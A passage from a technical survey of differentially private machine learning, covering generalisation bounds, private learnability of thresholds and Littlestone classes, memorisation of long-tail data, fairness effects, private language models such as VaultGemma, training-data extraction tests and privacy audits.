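|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Every pair of neighbours | Probability of every outcome |
| Stability bound for Langevin methods | Every pair of neighbours | Average loss on any record |
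| Mutual information | Average over the source | Average log-ratio |

The average information a program reveals about its data can be small even when an unusual person loses all privacy. Suppose one person in a million has a certain diagnosis, and a program that trains on 10,000 independent records also publishes whether anyone in the data has it. The answer is "no" about 99% of the time, so it carries 0.056 nats of information. That much information alone allows an expected generalisation gap of at most 0.17 percentage points. But if Jane is the only person with the diagnosis who could have been in the data, a "yes" proves that she was, so the program is not differentially private.

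Even publishing one person's whole record would barely affect the bound. If the record contains 1,000 nats (about 180 bytes), the average information rises to about 10 nats and the bound on the generalisation gap to 2.2 percentage points. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) uses a stability condition that allows for such a disclosure. The condition averages the KL divergence over the records, leaving out one at a time, and the paper notes that compromising a single record is not a problem for generalisation.

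The incoherence bounds are also insensitive to individual outliers. An unusual patient's gradient may differ sharply from everyone else's, but the bounds average over which record to leave out, so one large difference among 10,000 records has little effect on them.

### How tight the bounds are for real networks

Harel and colleagues tested their bound on networks with four hidden layers, trained with SGLD to sort handwritten digits into two groups. The table gives the temperature as a multiple of 1/n. Their bound holds with 99% probability over the choice of dataset.

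| Temperature × n | Training error | Test error | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10.7% | 11.6% | 0.10 |
| 6.7 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.23 |
| 2.5 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| 0 (no noise) | 0.01% | 2.3% | above 1 |

Guessing gives an error of 50% on this task, so the bound is informative only if the training error plus the bound is below 50%. The first three rows meet this condition. In the third, the bound on the gap is 38 percentage points, while the measured gap is 0.8 percentage points. The noise raised the test error from 2.3% to 3.6%.

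At low temperatures, a generalisation bound must depend on the labels to be informative. A large network can fit random labels almost perfectly, while its error on new data stays at 50%. A bound that has the same value for random and real labels must be at least as large as that gap. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) concludes that many earlier bounds are therefore vacuous for such networks when the temperature is below 1/n. Its own bounds extend to lower temperatures.

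Many bounds computed from gradient lengths are also too large, though they may still help to compare runs. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that such a bound was far above the observed generalisation gap for image-generating models, but described gradient lengths as a useful indicator of that gap.

The noise in private training is usually weaker than the temperature-based bound needs. One example is the DP-SGD run with 60,000 examples, batches of about 600, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps. With a clipping norm of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, its temperature is 0.13/n, about 19 times lower than in the third row of the table. The step-by-step information bound is about 31. The bound derived from privacy is much smaller because it accounts for random sampling. The Rényi divergence of order 2 totals 0.064 and is never smaller than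 the average privacy loss, so the expected gap is at most 0.18.

Raising the temperature until the other bounds become informative can make the model worse. In linear regression with d parameters, Harel and colleagues calculate that the noise adds about dτ/2 to the training loss. This increase is harmless if τ is much smaller than 1/d, but a small bound on the gap needs τ to be much larger than 1/n. Both conditions can be met only with far more records than parameters. The digit networks had more parameters than records and still trained at these temperatures, so the regression formula overestimates the harm for them, but there is no theorem yet for how much noise a given network can tolerate.

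## What private learning cannot do, or does worse

A private model overfits little, but it can still be less accurate than an ordinary one. Some tasks need more records under privacy, and a few that are easy without it become impossible. Privacy also makes rare cases harder to learn, because a dataset may contain only one example of each.

### Learning a threshold

Suppose people qualify for a grant if their income is at or below a cutoff that the analyst doesn't know. The analyst sees the incomes of n random applicants and whether each one qualified, and has to predict whether other applicants qualify.

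Without privacy, learning the cutoff takes few records. The analyst can estimate it as the highest income that qualified, and predictions are then wrong only for people whose incomes fall between the estimate and the true cutoff. With 30 records, the probability that these people make up more than 10% of applicants is at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This bound holds however finely the data record incomes.

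This estimate is one applicant's exact income, so it is not private. For a private method, the number of records needed depends on N, the number of possible incomes. To see why, suppose half of the applicants have income u and qualify, while the other half have the next higher possible income and do not. Only a cutoff of u is right for both halves. There is one such case for each u, and changing n records turns any case into any other. Under pure differential privacy, a method that finds the right cutoff 90% of the time must therefore output every other cutoff with probability at least 0.9e^(−εn). These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

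n ≥ ln(0.9N)/ε.

At ε = 0.1, that is 110 records for 65,536 possible incomes and 443 for 2⁶⁴.

When δ > 0, this argument fails once n exceeds about ln(1/δ)/ε, because group privacy then guarantees almost nothing. *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that needs only about log* N records, ignoring smaller factors. log* N ("log-star") is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to bring N down to 1 or less.

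| Possible incomes, N | Pure privacy, log₂ N | With δ > 0, log* N |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 4 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 5 |
| 2^65,536 | 65,536 | 5 |

Earlier bounds grew as 8^(log* N), then 2^(log* N), then (log* N)^1.5. At log* N = 5, these are 32,768, 32 and 11.

### Why the number of records must grow

Mark Bun and others proved in 2015 that a private method whose output is a cutoff needs at least on the order of log* N records. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) extended this lower bound to methods that may output any prediction rule. The proof assumes ε = 0.1 and δ somewhat below 1/n².

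1. A complicated rule could treat every income differently. The proof uses Ramsey's theorem, which finds regular patterns in any large enough structure, to pick out a set of incomes on which the method behaves simply. Within this set, the probability of predicting "qualifies" depends almost entirely on how many training records lie below the income in question. The set has roughly as many members as remain after taking the logarithm of N n times.
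2. An accurate method must usually predict "yes" for low incomes and "no" for high ones. Its probability of "yes" therefore drops by at least 1/(4n) at some training record.
3. If that record moves within the gap between its neighbours, the drop moves with it. Someone who could run the method about n² times on the same data could find the drop by binary search, and so find the record. Privacy limits how much these runs can reveal, so the set from step 1 can have at most about 2^(n²) members, leaving out logarithms in the exponent.

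If n were much smaller than log* N, the set would be larger than this. So no private method can learn thresholds on an infinite set, such as the whole numbers.

This is consistent with the results on generalisation, because the difficulty lies in fitting the training data. Alon and colleagues use a lemma showing that any private learner can be turned into one that fits its own training records, though the new learner needs nine times as many records.

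For numbers stored in a computer, log* N is at most about 5, so constants matter more than this growth. An analyst can also round incomes to a fixed grid, but if most applicants fall between two neighbouring grid points, rounding may erase the difference between those who qualify and those who don't.

### Online learning and the Littlestone dimension

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the correct answer. Suppose there are seven possible incomes and eight possible rules, including one under which nobody qualifies. An opponent asks about the fourth income and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was, which leaves four rules that still fit. The opponent then does the same with the middle of the remaining range, leaving two rules and then one, so the learner makes three mistakes. A learner that always predicts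 what most of the remaining rules predict never makes a fourth, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner. Here it is 3. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) shows that for thresholds on N points it is log₂(N + 1) rounded down. On an infinite set of points it is infinite. Learning from a random sample without privacy depends instead on the VC dimension, the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds this is always 1, because no cutoff can reject a lower income and accept a higher one.

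A theorem by Saharon Shelah implies that every class with Littlestone dimension d contains about log d thresholds. Alon and colleagues conclude that learning any such class privately needs at least on the order of log* d records, and is impossible if d is infinite. Linear classifiers on unrestricted real numbers have infinite Littlestone dimension, since a threshold is a linear classifier with one input. They can still be learned privately if a wide enough margin separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

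*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2020) proved the converse, that every class with finite Littlestone dimension has a private learner for some δ > 0. A class is therefore privately learnable exactly when it is online learnable.

The method starts from an online learner that makes at most d mistakes. If this learner has made d mistakes on a sample, it must have found the true rule, because otherwise one more example could force another mistake. If it has made fewer, the method runs it on two samples and looks for a point where the two resulting rules disagree. It gives that point a random label and feeds the invented example to the run whose rule it contradicts. That run makes one more mistake, and the label is right half the time. After enough rounds, some accurate rule comes up repeatedly, even on new samples. The method then repeats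 the procedure on many separate batches of records, so that changing one record affects only one batch, and privately publishes the rules that occur often. A final private step picks an accurate rule from this list.

The equivalence does not cover computing time. *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (2020) shows that it does not carry over to efficient algorithms.

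### How many records are enough

The 2020 proof required a number of records doubly exponential in d. Badih Ghazi and others reduced this to about d⁶ in 2021. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) reduced it to about d⁵, and *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, October 2026) reduced it to d log d.

Thresholds need far fewer records than that. Several researchers had conjectured that the same is true of every class with a small VC dimension, with the number of records growing only as a power of log* d. In November, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) disproved this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. For every L ≥ 4, they construct a class with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L that needs on the order of L log L records under privacy. Without privacy, a fixed number of records is enough for all of these classes.

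The proof relies on a simpler task. There is a hidden chain of m = L − 2 sets of words, each contained in the next. Each record specifies one of these sets, chosen at random, and the learner must output any word in the largest set. Without privacy, one record is enough, because every word in its set is also in the largest set.

About n/m records name each set. If those records are hidden, (m + 1)⁴ candidates for the set are equally likely, and each would add different new words to the chain. The chance of naming a word that first appears in that set is then at most 1/(m + 1)⁴. At ε = 1, restoring the records can raise this chance by at most a factor of about e^(n/m), ignoring δ. For the chances at all m levels to add up to nearly 1, e^(n/m) has to be about m³, so n has to be about 3m ln m.

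The Littlestone dimension of a class determines whether it can be learned privately, but two classes with the same dimension can need very different numbers of records.

### When accuracy depends on single examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes a difficulty that can arise even in small, finite problems. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the data. A model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label much more reliably when trained with the example than without it.

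Suppose a collection of photographs consists of many groups, each showing, say, one species from one angle. All photographs in a group have the same yes-or-no label, but knowing the labels of other groups doesn't help predict it. Following one of Feldman's examples, let 500 uncommon groups each make up 0.1% of all photographs, and 500,000 very rare groups each make up 0.0001%, so that each kind accounts for half of the photographs.

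A training set of 1,000 photographs contains exactly one photograph from each of about 184 of the uncommon groups and about 500 of the very rare ones. Memorising the 184 labels from the uncommon groups lowers the error on new photographs by 9.2 percentage points compared with guessing, while memorising the other 500 lowers it by only 0.025 points. With one photograph from each group, the learner can't tell the uncommon groups from the very rare ones, so it has to memorise all 684 labels to get the benefit.

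Differential privacy prevents this. Two datasets that differ only in one photograph's label are neighbours under replacement, so a private model's predictions cannot reliably reveal that label. The model's average error on groups seen once is therefore at least 1/(1 + e^ε) when δ is negligible.

| Method | Error on new photographs |
|---|---|
| Memorise every label | 34.2% |
| Any private method, ε = 5 | at least 34.3% |
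| Any private method, ε = 1 | at least 39.1% |
| Any private method, ε = 0.1 | at least 42.9% |
| Guess for groups seen once | 43.4% |

Feldman also calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups, 50,000 examples and ten equally common classes, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. The best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

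The accuracy lost to privacy depends on how many groups have a frequency of around 1/n. If there are none, an example that occurs once almost certainly comes from a much rarer group, so ignoring it does little harm. If there are many, the best strategy may be to memorise even labels that could be wrong, since a learner can't distinguish a mislabelled photograph from an unusual one. In some problems, accurate learners must also retain details irrelevant to the task, according to *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020).

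### Tracing the effect of one training image

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real image classifiers. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the training images. For every training image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not.

For about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, including the image in training raised accuracy on that image by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen images.

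They then searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Share of test images in a pair | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on one training image | 31 of 33 | 774 of 888 | 1,298 of 1,462 |

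Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the loss came from the test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The long-tail theory predicts this result. However, some of the pairs are artefacts. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs looked alike but did not come from the same set of photographs.

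### Would more data or better features help?

More data helps if groups that appeared only once then appear several times. In the photograph example, 10,000 records would include each uncommon group about ten times, and the harm from not memorising single examples would fall from 9.2 points to 0.26. With a million records, it would rise to 9.2 points again, because the very rare groups would typically appear about once. Whether more data solves the problem therefore depends on how far the tail of rare groups extends.

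Better features can also help, because the groups depend on how the model represents its inputs. If a new representation places an unusual bird close to ordinary birds, the model can predict the bird's label without having seen another like it. MNIST, whose digits vary little, has few influential pairs.

One experiment by Feldman and Zhang may support this objection less strongly than it seems to. They kept the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then met their threshold for memorisation, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. But the fixed features could themselves contain the memorised information, because the original network was trained on every image. A private developer would have to learn such features privately or from public data.

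The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether the theoretical settings in which memorisation is necessary resemble typical data.

### Who loses accuracy

If privacy mainly harms predictions that rely on few examples, small groups should lose the most. For a proportion estimated at ε = 0.1, for example, the Laplace noise is well below the usual sampling error in a group of 10,000 people, but almost three times the sampling error in a group of 100.

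Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported in 2019 that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports experiments with a more extreme disparity, in which DP-SGD preserved accuracy for majority groups but reduced it to nearly zero for some small groups.

Besides group size, feature strength and clipping contribute to the differences in error between groups. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives error bounds that depend on both. Clipping removes more from groups with larger gradients, so the model learns their features less well. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum clipping norm in methods that adjust the norm during training. This reduced the differences between groups and improved accuracy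 for the worst-off class.

The effect also varies with the method and the data. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) studied programs that produce artificial records resembling real ones. Strong privacy put the minority at a disadvantage when the program modelled each group separately, but had no visible effect on MST, a simple method whose other errors were probably larger.

Training without privacy would not necessarily be fairer to these groups, because the people who lose the most accuracy under privacy may also be those who most need its protection. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri that minority groups are more vulnerable to attacks that detect whether a person's record was in the training data.

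### False statements by private language models

A language model that has not learned a fact may generate a false one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training makes this more common. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data. These included 124 on AI and 231 on science. The privacy guarantee covered sequences of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

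The researchers gave each model an article's title and had it write the text. A second language model split the result into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims the second model judged correct.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
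| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. On the AI articles, the private model at ε = 8 did slightly worse than the original model, although that difference could be chance. Private fine-tuning preserved knowledge from the original training, and on older articles the private model did about as well as the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

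The results of automatic checking often differed from the judgements of five computer science students on whether the source supported a claim, but the students found the same overall pattern. Among the better AI articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims, compared with 32% at ε = 16.

The difference was larger for VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained privately from the start at ε = 2. On the science articles, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2, a non-private model trained on the same data mixture. Gemma 2 has twice as many parameters, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. But Gemma 3, which is about the same size as VaultGemma, scored 50.4%. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019 before any of these articles existed, scored 39.1%.

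Ramesh and colleagues suggest that privacy noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely. They also trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences, and at ε = 13 or below even 60 were not enough.

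Rarity alone cannot explain that last result. By group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 13 for one record weakens to about ε = 780 for 60 copies, which is too weak to prevent a private model from learning a fact repeated that often. Another algorithm or a larger dataset might therefore make it possible. The test used only five facts at each frequency, and the models were not trained to express uncertainty when they did not know an answer.

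## Accuracy and memorisation in privately trained neural networks

Ramesh and colleagues found that a language model trained entirely with privacy noise showed no more knowledge than one from 2019. Privately trained image classifiers can do much better or much worse than that comparison suggests. Their accuracy depends largely on batch size and on whether the model has useful features before private training begins.

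### Progress on image classification

CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is a common test. Ordinary networks classify more than 99% of its test images correctly. Private networks do far worse, as Saloni Modi and colleagues recount in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh reached the best accuracy at ε ≈ 1, about 60%, in 2021. Getting above 80% required an ε of about 8, in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* by De, Berrada and colleagues (2022).

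| Private training on CIFAR-10 | ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work cited by Dörmann and colleagues | 7.53 | 66.2% |
| Dörmann and colleagues, 2021 | 4.21 | 66.2% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2021 | about 1 | 60% |
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | 56.4% |
| De and colleagues, 2022 | about 8 | over 80% |

De and colleagues used very large batches and augmentation multiplicity. They made several altered copies of each training image, for example by flipping or shifting it, and averaged the copies' gradients before clipping. Clipping limits the length of this average to C, just as it would for a single gradient, so the extra copies do not increase the privacy loss. Modi and colleagues had less computing power, so they trained a similar network with smaller batches and no augmentation. It reached 70.1% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 79.5% for the original. Other settings may also have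 differed, so these two techniques may not explain the whole difference.

Tramèr and Boneh used fixed, hand-designed image features. At ε = 1, this worked slightly better than a deep network, which has to learn its features from noisy gradients. With less noise, the deep network performs better because it can learn better features.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a much higher accuracy of 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but its privacy guarantee covers only the images, not their labels. In a hospital's dataset, the label might be the diagnosis, which is often the most sensitive part of the record.

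Pretraining improves accuracy more than any of these methods. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the best accuracy that *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites without pretraining is 39.2% at ε = 8. De and colleagues reached 83.8% at ε = 0.5 by privately fine-tuning a model pretrained on other images.

The bounds for noisy gradient descent help explain this. The privacy error grows with the distance D from the starting point to a good solution, and pretraining shortens that distance. It also allows shorter runs, which need less noise per step. Retraining only the last layer leaves fewer parameters to add noise to. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) trained a two-layer network on private synthetic embeddings (embeddings are the lists of numbers by which a larger model represents images). This small network achieved a new best result on CIFAR-10,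 so most of the useful information must already have been in the embeddings.

### Is public web data free of privacy concerns?

Developers usually take pretraining data from the web and treat it as public, so the stated ε covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned this practice in a 2024 position paper. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) takes up their concern that calling such a model private gives a false sense of security. The model may have memorised personal details during pretraining, and adding noise during fine-tuning does not erase them. If the developer also publishes the weights, anyone can search the model for those details.

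The case for public pretraining is that the fine-tuning data are often the data that most need protection, since the web pages used for pretraining were already open to anyone. A hospital that privately fine-tunes a web-trained model on its patients' notes can give those patients a valid privacy guarantee, and the model will be far more accurate than one trained privately on the notes alone.

But people described on a publicly readable page have not necessarily agreed to its use. Someone may have posted another person's address without permission, and deleting the page would not remove the address from a trained model. The hospital's guarantee is still valid, but it covers only the patients, not the people on the web. A developer should therefore say which data an ε covers.

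Pretraining may help less with data that rarely appear on the web than it does on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which consist of everyday photographs much like those found there. The evidence is mixed, since the method based on embeddings also set a new best result on CAMELYON17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes.

Developers can avoid the problem by pretraining on images that contain no one's data. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) proposes learning from randomly generated images. The alternative is to make all of the training private, which for language models requires a great deal of data and computation.

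### Scaling laws for private language models

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amounts of training data and computation. Developers use these laws to plan large runs that they can afford only once. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out a version for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

The central quantity is the noise-to-batch ratio, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. With a clipping norm of 1, it is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient. The noise multiplier determines the privacy loss, but the noise-to-batch ratio is a better guide to how well the model learns.

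McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words. They trained with 18 noise levels and without noise, then fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and noise-to-batch ratio. They used a privacy accountant to compute this ratio for any chosen ε, dataset size and batch size, so they did not have to train a model for every combination.

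This shortcut assumes that batch size matters only through the ratio. All the runs used batches of 1,024. The assumption is reasonable when privacy noise is much larger than minibatch noise, but it may understate the benefit of larger batches, which also reduce minibatch noise.

The results differ greatly from those for ordinary training:

| | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size for 10²² arithmetic operations | about 10 billion parameters | about 100 million |
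| Training tokens per parameter | about 20 | typically 1,000 to 100,000 (ε from 1 to 10) |
| Effect of more computation | keeps reducing the loss | eventually stops helping |

The limit on useful computation follows from the accounting. At a fixed ε, larger batches lower the noise-to-batch ratio at first, but it then levels off near its value for full-batch training,

√(T/(2ρ)) / N,

where T is the number of steps and N is the number of records. For 100 million records, 16,000 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, this is about 8 × 10⁻⁶. No increase in batch size can reduce it further. More data or a larger ε would lower the limit, but the developer also needs enough computation for larger batches to get close to it.

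McKenna and colleagues estimate that for 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss stops improving at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. They suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

Training with privacy noise does not follow the ordinary scaling laws, even when ε is very large. At ε = 1,000, the formal guarantee against detecting a person's record is meaningless, yet the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaved more as it does at ε = 1 than as it does without noise.

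### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open billion-parameter model trained privately from the start. Earlier models trained this way had at most hundreds of millions of parameters. No larger open one seems to have appeared by December 2026, although developers have privately fine-tuned larger models, such as GPT-J.

Training took 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. In units of the clipping norm C, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient had a standard deviation of

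0.614 / 517,989 = 0.0000012.

Across a billion coordinates, the noise vector's typical length was √10⁹ times the standard deviation per coordinate, or about 0.04. With batches of 1,024 and the same noise multiplier, it would have been about 19, far longer than any average of clipped gradients can be. The smaller sampling rate would have allowed a slightly lower multiplier, but not the roughly 500-fold reduction needed to bring the length back to 0.04.

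Noise may have made up more than 4% of each step, despite the figure of 0.04. The clipped gradients of different sequences point in different directions, so their average can be much shorter than C.

Each sequence had 1,024 tokens, so the run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. Google's dataset contained 13 trillion tokens, so the run used each sequence about four times on average. Google chose short sequences to save computation for larger batches. The scaling law predicted the final loss to within 1%.

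To run Poisson sampling with batches of a fixed size, Google's program filled unused places with blanks and discarded sequences that did not fit. The hardware set-up in the *VaultGemma* report implies 524,288 places per batch, almost nine standard deviations above the expected batch size, so the program would practically never have had to discard a sequence.

The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without privacy. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

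| Benchmark | Random guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
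| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now gives models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This fits most rows, though VaultGemma is clearly behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag. GPT-2's score on ARC-Challenge is higher than Gemma 3's and may be a mistake. The BoolQ scores of VaultGemma and GPT-2 are not very informative, because always answering "yes" would be right about 62% of the time.

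VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which fits the earlier finding that privately trained models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, that the model essentially cannot provide a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many.

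Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence does not necessarily correspond to a single document, let alone a single person. Someone whose name appears on 50 web pages could be in 50 sequences or more. Sinha and McKenna say a guarantee for each user would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom, but web text rarely makes that clear.

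Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Google gave better sources more weight, so the training data could include the same document up to seven times, although fewer than three was typical for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. By group privacy, k copies together have a privacy parameter of kε, and δ grows to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1):

| Copies of a sequence | ε | δ |
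|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0000004 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 |

With 13 or more copies, this calculation no longer guarantees any protection. Two web pages with the same text could reach that number if Google included each seven times.

### Does VaultGemma reproduce its training data?

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples from its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether the model continued with the next 50, either exactly or with differences of at most 10%. There were no matches, so if the samples were independent, the true match rate for text chosen this way is probably below three in a million. Every non-private Gemma model had a detectable match rate.

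In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for memorisation where it was most likely. They took passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, that met three conditions:

- The passage of 100 tokens appeared at least five times in the Pile.
- Its first half had only one continuation anywhere in the collection.
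- The second half was not simple repetition or already contained in the first.

After they converted the text to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, or about 1,100.

| Model | Exact | At most 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

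VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8% with five attempts per passage. The rate for a single attempt was 4.3% when the continuation had to be 75 tokens long.

The two tests are consistent with each other. Google sampled evenly, so most of its passages probably occurred only once or a few times, and the privacy guarantee is strongest for such passages. Diwan and colleagues chose repeated text, for which the guarantee is weak or absent, and they agree that their results do not violate it.

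In one of their examples, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a code of 40 random-looking characters, and produced the second half. A model that had not been trained on the code would have about one chance in 10²⁴ of producing the second half correctly. If the code had been in one training sequence, the privacy guarantee would limit the chance to about one in nine billion, and if it had been in seven, to about one in 50,000. If Google's privacy accounting is correct, the code therefore probably appeared in more than seven sequences.

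Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that a passage was in it or count the copies. They used the number of copies in the Pile as a rough substitute. They also had no comparison set of passages known to be absent from the training data, and a model can complete some text correctly without having seen that exact passage. Gemma 2 is an imperfect comparison because it has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models usually memorise more. Llama 3.2 is about the same size as VaultGemma, but Meta trained it on different data.

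They also gave the model 200 prompts, such as a request for the phone number of someone with a common first name. In two cases, the answer contained details that matched a real person. They warn that this does not prove memorisation, because a model that combines common names with well-known employers will sometimes describe a real person by chance.

### Why audits disagree about leakage

How much leakage an audit finds depends greatly on what the auditor can see. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, let the auditor see every noisy gradient. They insert many test records, called canaries, into one training run and leave out others. For each canary, the auditor measures how far each noisy gradient points in the canary's direction and adds up the results. The auditor then fits one normal distribution to the totals for the canaries that were present and another to the totals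 for those that were absent, whereas earlier methods turned each total into a yes-or-no guess about whether the canary was in the data.

On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, an audit using a single training run found that ε was at least about 6.7. Two earlier one-run methods gave lower bounds of 4.7 and 3.3. The proved value is therefore close to the actual ε for an adversary who can follow the whole run and insert gradients.

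Most adversaries see only the finished model and can at most add ordinary records to the data. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues showed that a small change to DP-SGD brings the measured leakage in this setting close to zero. After each epoch, their program scores every example, usually by the largest coordinate of its gradient, and drops the highest-scoring examples in each class for the rest of training. On CIFAR-10 it dropped five per class each time, or 10% of the data over 100 epochs.

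The change does not affect the proved ε, because each score depends only on the example itself and on the current model, which is already private. Suppose the scores in one dataset are 9, 7, 5 and 3, and a neighbouring dataset has one more example, with score 8. Dropping the two highest leaves 5 and 3 in the first and 7, 5 and 3 in the second, so the datasets still differ in only one example. The usual composition argument then applies to the next step. A filter that compared each example with the dataset's average gradient would not have this property, because one record could change every score.

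For each audit, Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without. The table shows the measured lower bounds when the proved ε was 10.

| Canary | Dataset | DP-SGD | Filtered DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to mislead the network | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image altered to mislead the network | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
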